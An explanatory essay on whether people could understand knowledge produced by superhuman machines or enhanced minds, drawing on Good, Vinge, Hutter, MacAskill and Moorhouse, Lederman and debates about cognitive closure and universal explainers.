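# Human understanding of machine-generated knowledge, and communication between enhanced and unenhanced people

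## What does it mean to understand a result, and why might people fall behind?

Machines now produce mathematical proofs, game strategies and scientific predictions that people can sometimes confirm are correct without being able to say why. If machines keep improving, the gap between what they produce and what people understand could grow. A related gap could open between people if drugs, genetic changes, implants or other technology raised some people's capacities beyond what people ordinarily have. People enhanced in this way might find it hard to explain themselves to everyone else. People mostly want to know why a machine's result holds, but they usually want other people to understand them in return.

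### Good's argument and its weak step

The classic reason for expecting machines to pull far ahead comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in three steps:

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can.
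3. Those machines could design better ones still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would end up far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but no one did. He expected to understand it at least in part, because he thought a theory of how groups of brain cells work together would go some way towards explaining its behaviour. He made no such claim about the later machines, which other machines would design, and wrote, "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

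The third step is the weak one because a better designer does not guarantee that each round of design brings as large a gain as the last. The remaining improvements may be harder to find. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) supports this objection with evidence from drug and chip research. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies added enough money and labour to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

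This is an objection to fast and sustained growth, and Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. Slower growth could still leave people behind, but it would give them much more time to study what the machines had produced. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, Thorstad calculates, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which growth keeps accelerating towards a fixed date, the same increase takes just under eighteen months. A field can train a new generation in twenty years, but a mathematics journal may need more than eighteen months to referee its first paper on the subject.

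### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, adopted Good's argument but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become "awake", large networks that do the same, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The last two would enhance people, so the essay bears on both gaps. Vinge called the event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded", and said that science-fiction writers' most careful extrapolations now ended in "the unknowable". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept to that schedule in *The Technological Singularity*.

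Vinge's essay on the singularity is mostly about whether people can predict what comes after it. Readers often take it to say that life then would be beyond human comprehension, and it does end by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson on mind that has "passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, combined the two ideas in the phrase "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". But prediction and understanding are each possible without the other. Mathematicians may follow the proof of an open problem well enough once someone has written it down, even though nobody could say in advance how it would go. Babylonian astronomers could forecast eclipses without knowing what causes them. We therefore have little reason to conclude that people could not understand what superhuman minds do just because they cannot foresee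 it.

The essay's better argument for incomprehension rests on Vinge's distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. If machines are only faster, a person could take every step in their reasoning, and people fall behind because there is too much to read. More reading time would not help if machines differ from people as people differ from dogs. Whether any idea is beyond people in that way is a question about limits in principle, which an analogy with dogs cannot settle.

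Vinge thought that enhancing people was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building it from nothing, and in his 2005 talk he suggested that it could let researchers keep up as events accelerated. But researchers who kept up this way would leave their unenhanced colleagues behind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge reported a reviewer's warning that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He hoped for benign treatment of those who "remained unaltered", and wondered what fellow-feeling a greatly enlarged mind could have even with the person it used to be. He had no evidence for any of this, and said he had only analogies for the period after the singularity.

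### Trusting, checking and understanding

To say that people "cannot follow" a machine may mean several things, because a person can trust a result, check it or understand it. Trust is the simplest, and means accepting the result on the word of someone or something else. Most people trust that a bridge is safe in this way, often with good reason, since engineers have a track record. Checking a result means establishing that it is correct, by hand or by machine, whether or not anyone sees why it holds. Understanding a result means knowing why it holds well enough to explain it, adapt it and predict what would change if its conditions changed.

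These don't have to come in a fixed order. A mathematician may see why a theorem ought to be true years before anyone can check it. A program can check a proof that nobody has read, although whoever relies on that check is trusting the program. People could therefore partly lose their grasp of machine-made results, so that they can still check them but no longer understand them. This makes the AI proofs of 2026 a useful test case.

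Checking and well-placed trust can each give a person knowledge that something is true, but understanding why it is true takes more. In *Scientific Understanding*, Höhl (2024) gives the example that she can know she has blond hair just by looking at it, but understanding why involves connecting it to genes, inheritance, and her parents' hair.

Philosophers of science disagree about what the "something more" is. Henk de Regt, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, thinks it is an ability to use a theory. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) proposed a general criterion for when a theory is intelligible to the scientists who work with it, and *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) applies the current version to nine fields. Under this criterion, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise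 its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms "without performing exact calculations". They understand a phenomenon if they can explain it using such a theory, and if the explanation is internally consistent and fits the observations. For example, anyone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed canister will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. They need an equation only to calculate how much the pressure will rise. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024) reports that the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave much the same test in 1927.

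A theory that passes de Regt's test is intelligible, but one that fails may be intelligible too, because the test suits quantitative theories and other fields may need other tests. Intelligibility also depends on the scientists' skills and on the form in which they meet the theory. Physicists, for instance, use Feynman diagrams to reason visually about quantum field theory. A machine's result that nobody understands today may therefore become intelligible once people acquire new skills or someone finds a better way to present it.

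Some scientists already face a mild form of the problem with tools they built themselves. De Regt and colleagues describe astrophysicists whose simulations can be so complicated that it is unclear which features of the underlying model shaped the outcome. These astrophysicists may have a result that closely matches what telescopes record and still lack insight into how the model produced it. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopts de Regt's criterion because one can use it to test people's understanding in such cases.

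Kareem Khalifa's rival account does not require the special ability. On his view, as Höhl summarises it, scientific understanding is scientific knowledge of an explanation. Suppose a machine gives a chemist a correct explanation of a reaction. She has good scientific grounds for believing it and can repeat it accurately, but she cannot work anything out from it. She seems to have at least some understanding by Khalifa's standard, but she fails de Regt's test. Now suppose the machine gives her a simple but false story with which she can reason fluently. De Regt's account has more trouble with this case. A review of his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* objects that just-so stories, explanations made up to fit the facts, seem able to meet his conditions, and observes that he ties understanding only loosely to accuracy.

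The objection matters in practice for machine-made explanations, because a system might well give one that is easy to use but wrong. A demanding standard would draw on each philosopher and require both that the explanation be correct and that the person be able to use it.

### An example: adding odd numbers

Take the odd numbers in order and add them up: 1, then 1 + 3, then 1 + 3 + 5, then 1 + 3 + 5 + 7. The totals are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which are all square numbers. The general claim is that the first n odd numbers always add up to n squared:

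1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

A student may trust a teacher who says that the first n odd numbers add up to n². A more suspicious student can check every sum up to n = 100, where the last odd number is 199 and the total is 10,000, and will find that all hundred match. Checking is conclusive for those hundred cases, but it doesn't cover n = 101 or explain why the totals are squares.

Algebra extends the check to every n. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)². The claim is true for n = 1, so it is true for 2, then for 3, and so on. Some readers will see from this proof why the claim is true, but nobody needs to see why in order to confirm the proof. A program that manipulates symbols can confirm it.

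Now arrange the numbers as dots in a square, and label each dot by the odd number that contributed it, counting from the first:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The single 1 sits in the corner. The three 2s form an L-shaped border around it, making a square with sides of two. The five 3s form the next border, and the seven 4s form the one after that. Enlarging a square with sides of n takes n dots along one side, n along the other and one in the corner. That makes 2n + 1, which is always the next odd number. Anyone who sees this understands why the totals must be squares.

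De Regt and colleagues make the same distinction for mathematics in general. Every proof shows that a theorem is true, but an explanatory proof also shows why. They cite the philosopher Mark Steiner, who holds that an explanatory proof connects the theorem to the property that characterises its main object. The dots do roughly this, because a square has equal sides and the L-shaped border is exactly what it takes to lengthen both sides by one.

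The difference shows when the problem changes. With even numbers instead of odd ones, every border has one dot more than a square needs, so the dots must fill a rectangle of n by n + 1 (2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20, or 4 times 5). With a cube instead of a square, the borders become shells that cover three faces, and the shells of 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots must add up to cubes. A student who has only the table of a hundred sums has no reason to expect anything about cubes. The picture is also far shorter than the table, which fits Wilkenfeld's view of understanding as the compression of information. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets this view beside de Regt's account.

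### Two senses of "meaning"

"Meaning" can refer to a statement's content or to its importance to someone. Anyone who knows what odd numbers and squares are can restate the equation about odd numbers, but whether it matters depends on the person. A child may find it delightful and an accountant may have no use for it, even though both have read it correctly.

A person can grasp one kind of meaning without the other. A patient may care intensely about a finding on some protein but be unable to explain it. A mathematician may know every term in a machine-produced theorem and see no reason why anyone would have wanted it. A person can also know what a statement says without understanding why it is true, since one can read the claim about odd numbers without thinking of the dots.

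Several sections of Good's 1965 paper discuss what statements mean, how a machine might represent that meaning, and what such representations save. This is largely a technical problem. A clearer explanation or a better translation can help a reader who can no longer follow, but it won't necessarily make the reader care.

Understanding a person includes understanding what matters to them. De Regt and colleagues note that some psychologists aim at *Verstehen*, a German term for understanding people from within, by looking for the perspective from which someone's behaviour appears meaningful and appropriate. This requires imagining oneself in the other person's position. An unenhanced listener might follow every sentence an enhanced speaker says and still be unable to imagine being in the speaker's position.

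## Could an intelligence explosion leave a vacuum of meaning?

Some writers fear that an intelligence explosion would take both kinds of meaning from people at once. Knowledge would keep growing, but people could neither work out what it meant nor say why it mattered to them. The phrase "vacuum of meaning" describes this state well, but it has no clear originator, and no single writer sets out the whole argument for expecting it. Several writers each supply a part, and the parts fit together roughly like this:

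1. After an intelligence explosion, machines produce knowledge faster than people can interpret it.
2. The concepts in that knowledge drift away from the concepts people use.
3. People therefore stop being the ones who interpret new knowledge, and machines interpret it for one another.
4. People then lose the content of new knowledge, because they cannot say what it means, and its importance, because they cannot tell why it matters to them.

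The premises about speed and concepts correspond to Vinge's distinction between a faster mind and a qualitatively different one. People could make up for a lack of speed by choosing carefully what to study, but that would not help with concepts they are unable to understand.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give detailed reasons for expecting knowledge to grow faster than people can keep up with. They think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5 times a year, and that efficiency gains let the same computing power do about ten times as much work each year. Together, these trends would make the AI research workforce grow 25-fold a year,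 while human research effort grows by about 4%. If the two workforces were equal and both trends continued, the AI workforce would be about 24 times the size of the human one after a year and nearly 580 times after two.

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the century from 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this version, astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. Because human thought and learning are hard to speed up, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the decade to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

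But results don't grow in proportion to research effort, as Thorstad's figures on drugs and computer chips show. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the acceleration to be uneven. It would be greatest in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can test ideas by reasoning or simulation, and smaller in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

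Their main concern is that people would have too little time to make good decisions. That doesn't imply that the ideas themselves would be beyond anyone. People came to understand nuclear fission and the structure of DNA over the real century, so the compressed one illustrates a shortage of time. A milder shortage already exists, since no mathematician has time to read all of mathematics. Whether a larger one would be a disaster depends on how much of the new knowledge people would need to read.

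### A backlog of results

Suppose, for illustration, that people can digest 1,000 machine-made results a year. Digesting a result means turning it into something people can explain, teach and build on, which usually takes much longer than checking it. Suppose also that machines produce 2,000 results in the first year and double their output every year, and that one result in 100 matters to people.

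| Year | New results | Results people digest | Total undigested | New results that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 80 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 1,000 | 26,000 | 160 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 57,000 | 320 |

After five years, machines have produced 62,000 results and people have digested 5,000, leaving 57,000, or 92%, undigested. Only 620 of the 62,000 matter, and people could have digested all of them with plenty of time to spare if they had known which to pick. If they had picked at random, they would have digested only about 50 of them. The argument therefore depends on how people select results as well as on how many results there are.

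Under these assumptions, good selection would stop working by the seventh year, when machines would produce 1,280 results that matter, more than people can digest in a year. However, the share that matters doesn't have to stay at one in 100. For example, a hospital doesn't need twice as many treatments for a disease just because machines have found twice as many.

The example also treats every result as a separate job, but one explanation can often cover many results. A suspicious student might check a hundred sums of odd numbers, yet one square of dots explains them all. If someone finds explanations that each cover thousands of machine-made results, the backlog could shrink without anyone reading most of it. But it could grow faster than in the table if strange results take longer to understand than familiar ones.

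Someone still has to choose which results deserve attention. Journal editors and grant committees already choose from titles, summaries and reputations, long before anyone has fully understood the work. They can do this because the summaries use concepts they know. If the concepts became too unfamiliar, the problem would shift from the volume of results to who interprets them, because people would have to rely on machines to identify which ones matter.

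### How an explosion looks from outside and from inside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds running on ever better computers and asks how it would look to ordinary people outside it. At first the outsiders could record what the software minds did and study the recordings in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Later their equipment would be too slow to record it, and they could measure only coarse statistical properties, much as someone can take the temperature of a gas without following its molecules. The software minds might slow down and give people information as fast as people could absorb it, but a human brain has limited capacity at any speed. Hutter doubts that outsiders would still associate what they saw with intelligence.

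He supports this with an argument from information theory. A society that handles a great deal of information has good reasons to compress it, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. So the society may look more like noise to outsiders as it becomes more intelligent.

This argument leaves open whether anyone can unpack the machines' ideas into terms that people already have. A compressed photograph also looks like noise to anyone who reads the raw file, but a program can unpack it and show the picture. The file looks like noise because of how the computer stores the photograph, not because people can't understand its subject. Compression can even help a reader who already has the right concepts, as the square of dots does.

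Hutter argues that if faster computers speed up every software mind and its surroundings by the same factor, the minds will find their own lives unchanged. They will see only that the outside world has slowed down, and the people in it will seem slower "but not dumber". If he is right, a vacuum of meaning would affect only the people outside. The software minds could go on interpreting their results and, if they care about anything, caring about them as scientists do now.

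Hutter also describes a case in which people could understand what the machines were doing. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no greater intelligence could play it better. If intelligence in general has a similar limit, and people are not far below it, machines at that limit could differ from one another only in speed and in the information they have. Outsiders could then understand them by playing the recordings slowly.

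Intelligence has an upper limit on the formal measure that Hutter uses. It scores each agent between zero and one for how well it can be expected to achieve goals across all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. Hutter thinks people are probably well below the top, though he can't rule out that they are close to it. Even if we knew people's exact score, we couldn't tell whether they could understand more intelligent minds, because nobody knows how large a difference in score makes one mind incomprehensible to another.

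The premise that machine concepts will drift beyond human understanding therefore rests mainly on extrapolation from worms to dogs to people, much like Vinge's analogy. Nobody can give a direct example of a concept that people cannot form, because giving the example would mean forming the concept. Whether such cognitive closure exists is a question for philosophy and psychology, and the answer doesn't depend on how fast machines do research. Machine concepts might also drift a long way and still be understandable to anyone willing to study them for years, as the concepts of modern physics are.

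### Could machines explain what they find?

An obvious reply is that a machine clever enough to find a result should be clever enough to explain it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) develops an ambitious version of this reply. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. The paper raises a concern much like the one behind the vacuum argument, that people living alongside such machines would by default be "epistemically disempowered", in a world that rests on knowledge nobody understands. As an alternative, it proposes "Explanatory Optimism", the view that any knowledge a machine has can become human knowledge. On this view, researchers would study what a machine had learned and pass it on, so an explosion of machine knowledge would bring an explosion of human understanding with it.

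If Explanatory Optimism is true, it protects the content of machine knowledge and removes the worry about drifting concepts. But the paper states these benefits conditionally, and Explanatory Optimism is as much a bet as Hutter's pessimism. It also does little about speed, because a student might still need a month to follow an explanation, and people would have to choose which explanations were worth their time.

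Finding a result and explaining it are also different skills, and some brilliant researchers are poor lecturers. A machine might give an explanation that is easy to understand but false, and even a correct explanation might not make people care about the result.

### Whether people would stop interpreting

People who fall behind may still keep interpreting, but *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* warns of a breakdown in how most people decide what is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse had expected AI to improve how society reasons overall, despite some disruption. Fact-checking on social media works because people who disagree about the facts still mostly agree about what counts as evidence, and a run of shocking discoveries might destroy that agreement. AI forecasters could earn trust by building up a good record, but that takes time, and people would have very little.

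In the post's fictional scenario, set in 2034, a teacher called Sarah gets her news through an AI system that supposedly filters out manipulation. She cannot check the system, so she must either trust it blindly or trust nothing. Her enhanced colleagues try to explain what they are teaching, but she lacks the concepts to understand them.

The blogger has since retreated from much of this, and a note at the top of the post calls its language "overly dramatic and not carefully reasoned enough". They are still 70% confident that some form of epistemic collapse would occur during an intelligence explosion, but only 30% confident in the specific claims. On 14 March 2026 they added that society could probably avoid collapse if it adopted the tools for collective reasoning described by Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, but called this "a big if".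 These figures are one person's judgement, and there is no data from an intelligence explosion to check them against.

A reader of the post objected that people already take most of what they know on trust. The reader had never repeated the experiments that show the Earth goes round the Sun, but trusted the community that had done and scrutinised the work. The blogger makes a similar point about aeroplanes, which most passengers trust without knowing how they fly. The reader added that people tend to be right about things that affect their daily lives. Someone can be wrong about the age of the Earth without much harm, but a driver who is wrong about which side of the road to use will soon discover the mistake.

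This reply shows that a result can be important to people, but not that they can understand its content. A passenger flying to her daughter's wedding knows why the flight matters to her, even if she knows nothing about lift. The reply also depends on experts' understanding, which an intelligence explosion might remove. Passengers trust engineers who understand aeroplanes, but the vacuum argument concerns results that no person understands. Relying on experts is harder to justify when they are only passing on what a machine told them. Daily experience is also worse at correcting mistakes whose effects appear slowly. If a machine designs a building material that weakens after thirty years, the people living in the building may get no warning until then.

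People can also keep deciding what matters by choosing what to ask machines for. A health service could ask for a treatment and, without understanding how it works, measure whether patients recover. People would not fully understand the result, but they would still know why it matters and judge it against a human purpose.

This works less well for results that nobody thought to ask for. A person who has never heard of radiation will not ask a machine to measure it. The blogger says MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people might ignore a new consideration as important as the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Machines could tell people about such things, but people would have to understand at least part of the message to see why it matters.

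### Understanding without feeling

People can also understand something thoroughly without taking in its importance. The German-born philosopher Günther Anders called a related problem the "Promethean gap", after the Titan in Greek myth who gave people fire. In the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of Human Beings*, 1956), he argued that people could now make things whose effects they could not imagine. He called his contemporaries inverted utopians, because utopians imagine things they cannot make.

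His extreme case was the atomic bomb. Physicists could explain the chain reaction in detail, but Anders thought the people who built and dropped the bomb could not picture or feel what it would do to a city. More physics lessons would not have helped, so he urged people to stretch their imaginations, and he deliberately exaggerated to shock them into doing so. His example casts doubt on the last premise of the vacuum argument, that people lose content and importance together, because the bomb's makers had the content without a full sense of its importance. The aeroplane passenger, who has the importance without the content, is also a counterexample.

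The Canadian novelist R. Scott Bakker fears that understanding itself could leave a vacuum of meaning, which he called the "semantic apocalypse" in a 2008 lecture. Srnicek (2008), one of the respondents, reported in *The Semantic Apocalypse* Bakker's claim that neuroscience threatens ordinary ideas of meaning far more than any critique from literary theory. In *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips. An interview with R. Scott Bakker*, Bakker told Krašovec and Bauer that people cannot see into one another's brains, so they judge one another by cues and rules of thumb. He argued that these worked well enough while the only other minds around were human, but now people are learning the physical causes of behaviour, which their ancestors never had to deal with, and companies are designing machines to exploit the cues.

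In Bakker's example, teachers used to call some students lazy, but more students now arrive with a diagnosis that explains their behaviour. People follow a rule of thumb that an action with a physical cause in the brain is not the person's fault, so the explanation blocks moral judgement. As explanations multiply, Bakker expects moral judgement to become harder and finally impossible.

Bakker's version of the fear requires only facts about the brain that people can read and accept, not machines with alien concepts. More explanation would make the problem worse, so Explanatory Optimism gives no reason to worry less. But Bakker calls the example a "simplistic toy model" and says that neuroscience will have to confirm his theory of the mind. The example can also be read more hopefully. A teacher who learns that a pupil has dyslexia stops calling him lazy because she was wrong about him, and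 she can still apply the idea of laziness to a pupil who really is lazy.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *The semantic apocalypse* (2019) uses the same phrase for a different loss. It discusses poems and music that neural networks generate in the style of human artists. Anyone can read such a poem, but according to the essay, nobody meant anything by it. In a vacuum of meaning, by contrast, machine-made work would have plenty of content that people could not read.

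### Losing discovery

The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, asked what people would lose if AI went well and did everything better than they could. He grew up thinking that making a discovery was one way to live a good life. Discoveries are scarce because only one explorer can be first. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen and was devastated to arrive "without the reward of priority". If machines reached every new idea first, nobody could live a life of discovery. That loss might be irreparable if discovery is valuable in itself.

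Lederman came to reject this argument, partly because of a thought experiment. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin and saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions. Suppose it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier. We would not think Fleming's life had gone any worse, so his discovery's value cannot have come from being first. Lederman concludes that its value lay in what it brought about, including the understanding, Fleming's joy and the suffering it relieved.

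The thought experiment shows that being first to a discovery matters less than it seems to. But the alien never shared its penicillin, so Fleming still had patients to save. People would presumably receive any drug that a machine discovered, so a future Fleming would have no patients left to save. Lederman treats this separately, as the loss of work that meets other people's needs. He agrees that such work is good in itself and that losing it would be a real loss, but he thinks other goods would more than make up for it. He finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprives someone of the chance to be a hero.

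Lederman suggests several replacements. People would still have families, friends and art, and they could take on what the philosopher Bernard Suits called "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles", such as running a marathon or learning a piano piece. One reader objected that most people could not find real meaning in such projects. Lederman replied that academics may be the ones who struggle, because they are unusually attached to their work. Neither had evidence about how people would live in such a world, but most people have never made a discovery, and many already care about other things.

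Lederman therefore defends importance but does not address content, with one exception. He suggests that some understanding, for instance of mathematics or of the nature of our existence, is good in itself, even when someone or something else reached it first. Here importance depends on content, because people could enjoy that good only if they could still understand what the machines had found.

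Lederman still expects to grieve, and compares this to grieving for the local dialects of the Italian valley where his wife's parents live, which had separate words for chestnuts that were boiled, dried, or dried and then boiled with seasoning. Young people no longer speak the dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. Many in the valley are better off than their grandparents were, and even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, but the loss is still worth grieving. He expects the next generation to be at ease in a world where machines make the discoveries, but is less sure that he could adapt.

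His deepest worry is about belonging. He now feels part of humanity's attempt to advance knowledge, although he works in what he calls "a little backwater of human thought". He shares the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. If he could not understand the great projects of the future, he would no longer feel part of them. This worry is the best support for the last premise of the vacuum argument, because losing the content directly causes someone to lose a kind of importance.

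However, Lederman doesn't need full understanding to feel that he belongs. He admits that he cannot follow all the details of current leading work, but he follows enough to feel involved. Machines or human teachers might be able to explain later discoveries well enough for that, even if nobody could explain them completely.

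## Are there ideas that no human could ever understand?

No amount of teaching, however good, will get a chimpanzee to understand calculus, because a chimpanzee apparently cannot form the concepts. People may be equally unable to understand some of the ideas that machines could have.

### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Reflections on Language* (1975), distinguished problems, which human minds can solve in principle, from mysteries, which they can never solve. He thought of the mind as a biological organ whose structure makes it good at some tasks and bad at others. He suggested that the causes of human behavior might be a mystery.

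The philosopher Colin McGinn defined this idea in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot let it grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons are still real, so McGinn sees no guarantee that people can understand everything real. A mind may still notice that something needs explaining even if it is closed to the explanation. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as David Hume thought human minds did. It could never form the concept of an atom, and the physical world would always puzzle it, even though there is nothing miraculous about atoms.

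McGinn's own candidate for a closed theory is the theory of how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains this, but he doubts that people can grasp that property. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and studying the brain from outside reveals cells and signals but no experiences. He also argues that a full theory of a bat's mind would have to convey what echolocation feels like, which people cannot know, just as someone born blind cannot know what red looks like.

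A bat's experience is probably the most persuasive example of something people cannot understand. They cannot grasp the sensation itself, but they might be able to understand a theory of how it arises. McGinn's argument that consciousness in general is beyond human understanding relies largely on how baffling the problem feels. He concedes that the long history of failed attempts to solve it is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

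The astronomer Martin Rees extends the comparison with animals to physics. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, he suggests that fully understanding reality might require concepts that people are as unaware of as a monkey is of Darwinism.

These comparisons show that closure happens and that people have no special protection against it. They don't show that any mind could surpass people as far as people surpass monkeys. Unlike monkeys and chimpanzees, people have writing, notation and schools, and can ask what they are missing. But as McGinn points out, being able to state a problem doesn't guarantee being able to solve it.

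### A true theory that nobody can picture

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing the ability to produce a true theory with the ability to make intuitive sense of it. According to quantum mechanics, for example, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody can picture that, yet physicists can write down the equations and predict what particles will do. Conversely, people found Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy easy to grasp, and it was false. McGinn's bewilderment about consciousness therefore gives him no reason to think that the true theory of it is out of reach.

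This is a good reply to McGinn, but it is less reassuring about machines, because a correct theory that makes no sense to anyone is exactly what people fear machines will give them. The loss would be smaller if people could still reason with the theory, as physicists do with equations they cannot picture.

Intuitions can also change. Vlerick and Boudry cite the philosopher Robert McCauley's observation that people once found it just as strange to hear that the Earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space. They claim to have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that people can understand everything.

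In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) ask what it means to say that people cannot understand part of the world. In The Conversation, Boudry answers briefly that it depends on whether the claim is about unaided brains. Nobody can see X-rays, but people have built instruments that detect them. In the longer article, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis argue that people can go on inventing and combining such "mind extension devices" without limit. In their view, anyone who calls something a mystery should therefore have to show that no possible combination would bring people closer to solving it.

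Nobody could meet that standard, because nobody can list every future tool. Optimists cannot show that some combination of tools will always be enough, either. Much also depends on what a tool does for its user. X-ray film turns something invisible into a picture that a doctor can learn to read, whereas a machine that only answers the doctor's question may not improve her understanding.

### Is there a threshold for understanding?

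The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Boudry. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand. He compares this to computing. A pocket calculator can do only a few kinds of sum, but once a machine is flexible enough to run any program, further improvements only make it faster or give it more memory. Deutsch thinks people crossed a similar threshold for explanation. In his view, a superhuman mind could be faster and remember more, but people could make up for both with technology.

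The best support for the view that humans could understand any idea comes from the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing based his mathematical model of computing on a person who writes symbols on squared paper according to fixed rules. Someone with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time can therefore carry out any program that a computer can run. If a superhuman mind is a program, that person could work through every step of its thinking.

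But people can work through steps without understanding them. Suppose a clerk who has never heard of geometry follows a list of rules for rearranging symbols, and the rules generate a proof about triangles. The clerk writes out the proof with no idea that it is about triangles. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a man who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. The argument from pen and paper shows that people could reproduce a superhuman mind's output, very slowly, but not that they would know what any of it meant.

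Deutsch also argues that to believe in things people could never understand, however much speed and memory they added, is to believe in the supernatural. But monkeys cannot understand electrons, and electrons are not supernatural. Deutsch can reply that people, unlike monkeys, have passed the threshold for being universal explainers. Turing proved that universal computers are possible, but nobody has proved anything comparable about universal explainers.

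A long dispute on the forum LessWrong centered on this threshold. DragonGod, a pseudonymous contributor, had asked whether an AI could think a thought that no human could ever understand. DragonGod's side held that the human brain is a "universal learner". On this view, people fail to grasp a concept only when it is too large for their working memory, the few things a person can keep in mind at once, and paper or a computer can make up for that limit.

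One commenter asked whether this was true of people with IQs of 70, 80 and 90, and at which IQ it began. If there is a sharp threshold, some people should be just below it and others just above. If there isn't, universality comes in degrees, and some other mind could have more of it than the cleverest person. The commenter doubted that every human would invent quantum physics, even with eternal youth and a laptop.

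The objection is partly unfair, because inventing quantum physics is harder than learning it from a good teacher. But many people have had good teachers and still not learned it. Defenders of universality have to say that all of them lacked only time, memory or motivation. They may be right, but the claim is untested because nobody has had a thousand years to learn the subject.

Other commenters questioned whether anything is universal without qualification. One pointed out that no real computer is, because some programs will always be too big for it. Another compared languages to number notations. A notation that can express every whole number may be unable to express fractions, but someone who had only ever met whole numbers would think it complete. People might likewise think their concepts complete because they have never met an idea that doesn't fit them.

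Another argument came from evolution. Our ancestors built civilisations almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they were clever enough to do so, and slightly less clever relatives never built any. People may therefore be about as unintelligent as a species can be and still have a civilisation. This is a good reason to expect machines to surpass people by a wide margin, but it doesn't settle whether people could understand what the machines found. The first universal computers were very weak by modern standards too, yet with enough memory and time they could have run any program written since.

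### Could anyone recognise an idea beyond human reach?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we could make no sense of a language that was wholly untranslatable. To discover beings whose concepts had nothing in common with ours, we would first have to know that they were speaking and not just making noise. To know that, we would have to work out some of what they meant and believed, and we could do so only by assuming that they were right about many of the same things as we are. By then we would have translated part of their language.

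Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what exists does not depend on what people can recognise. He compared humanity to people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can never understand general relativity. If they were the only people alive, they could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that there was nothing like general relativity to understand.

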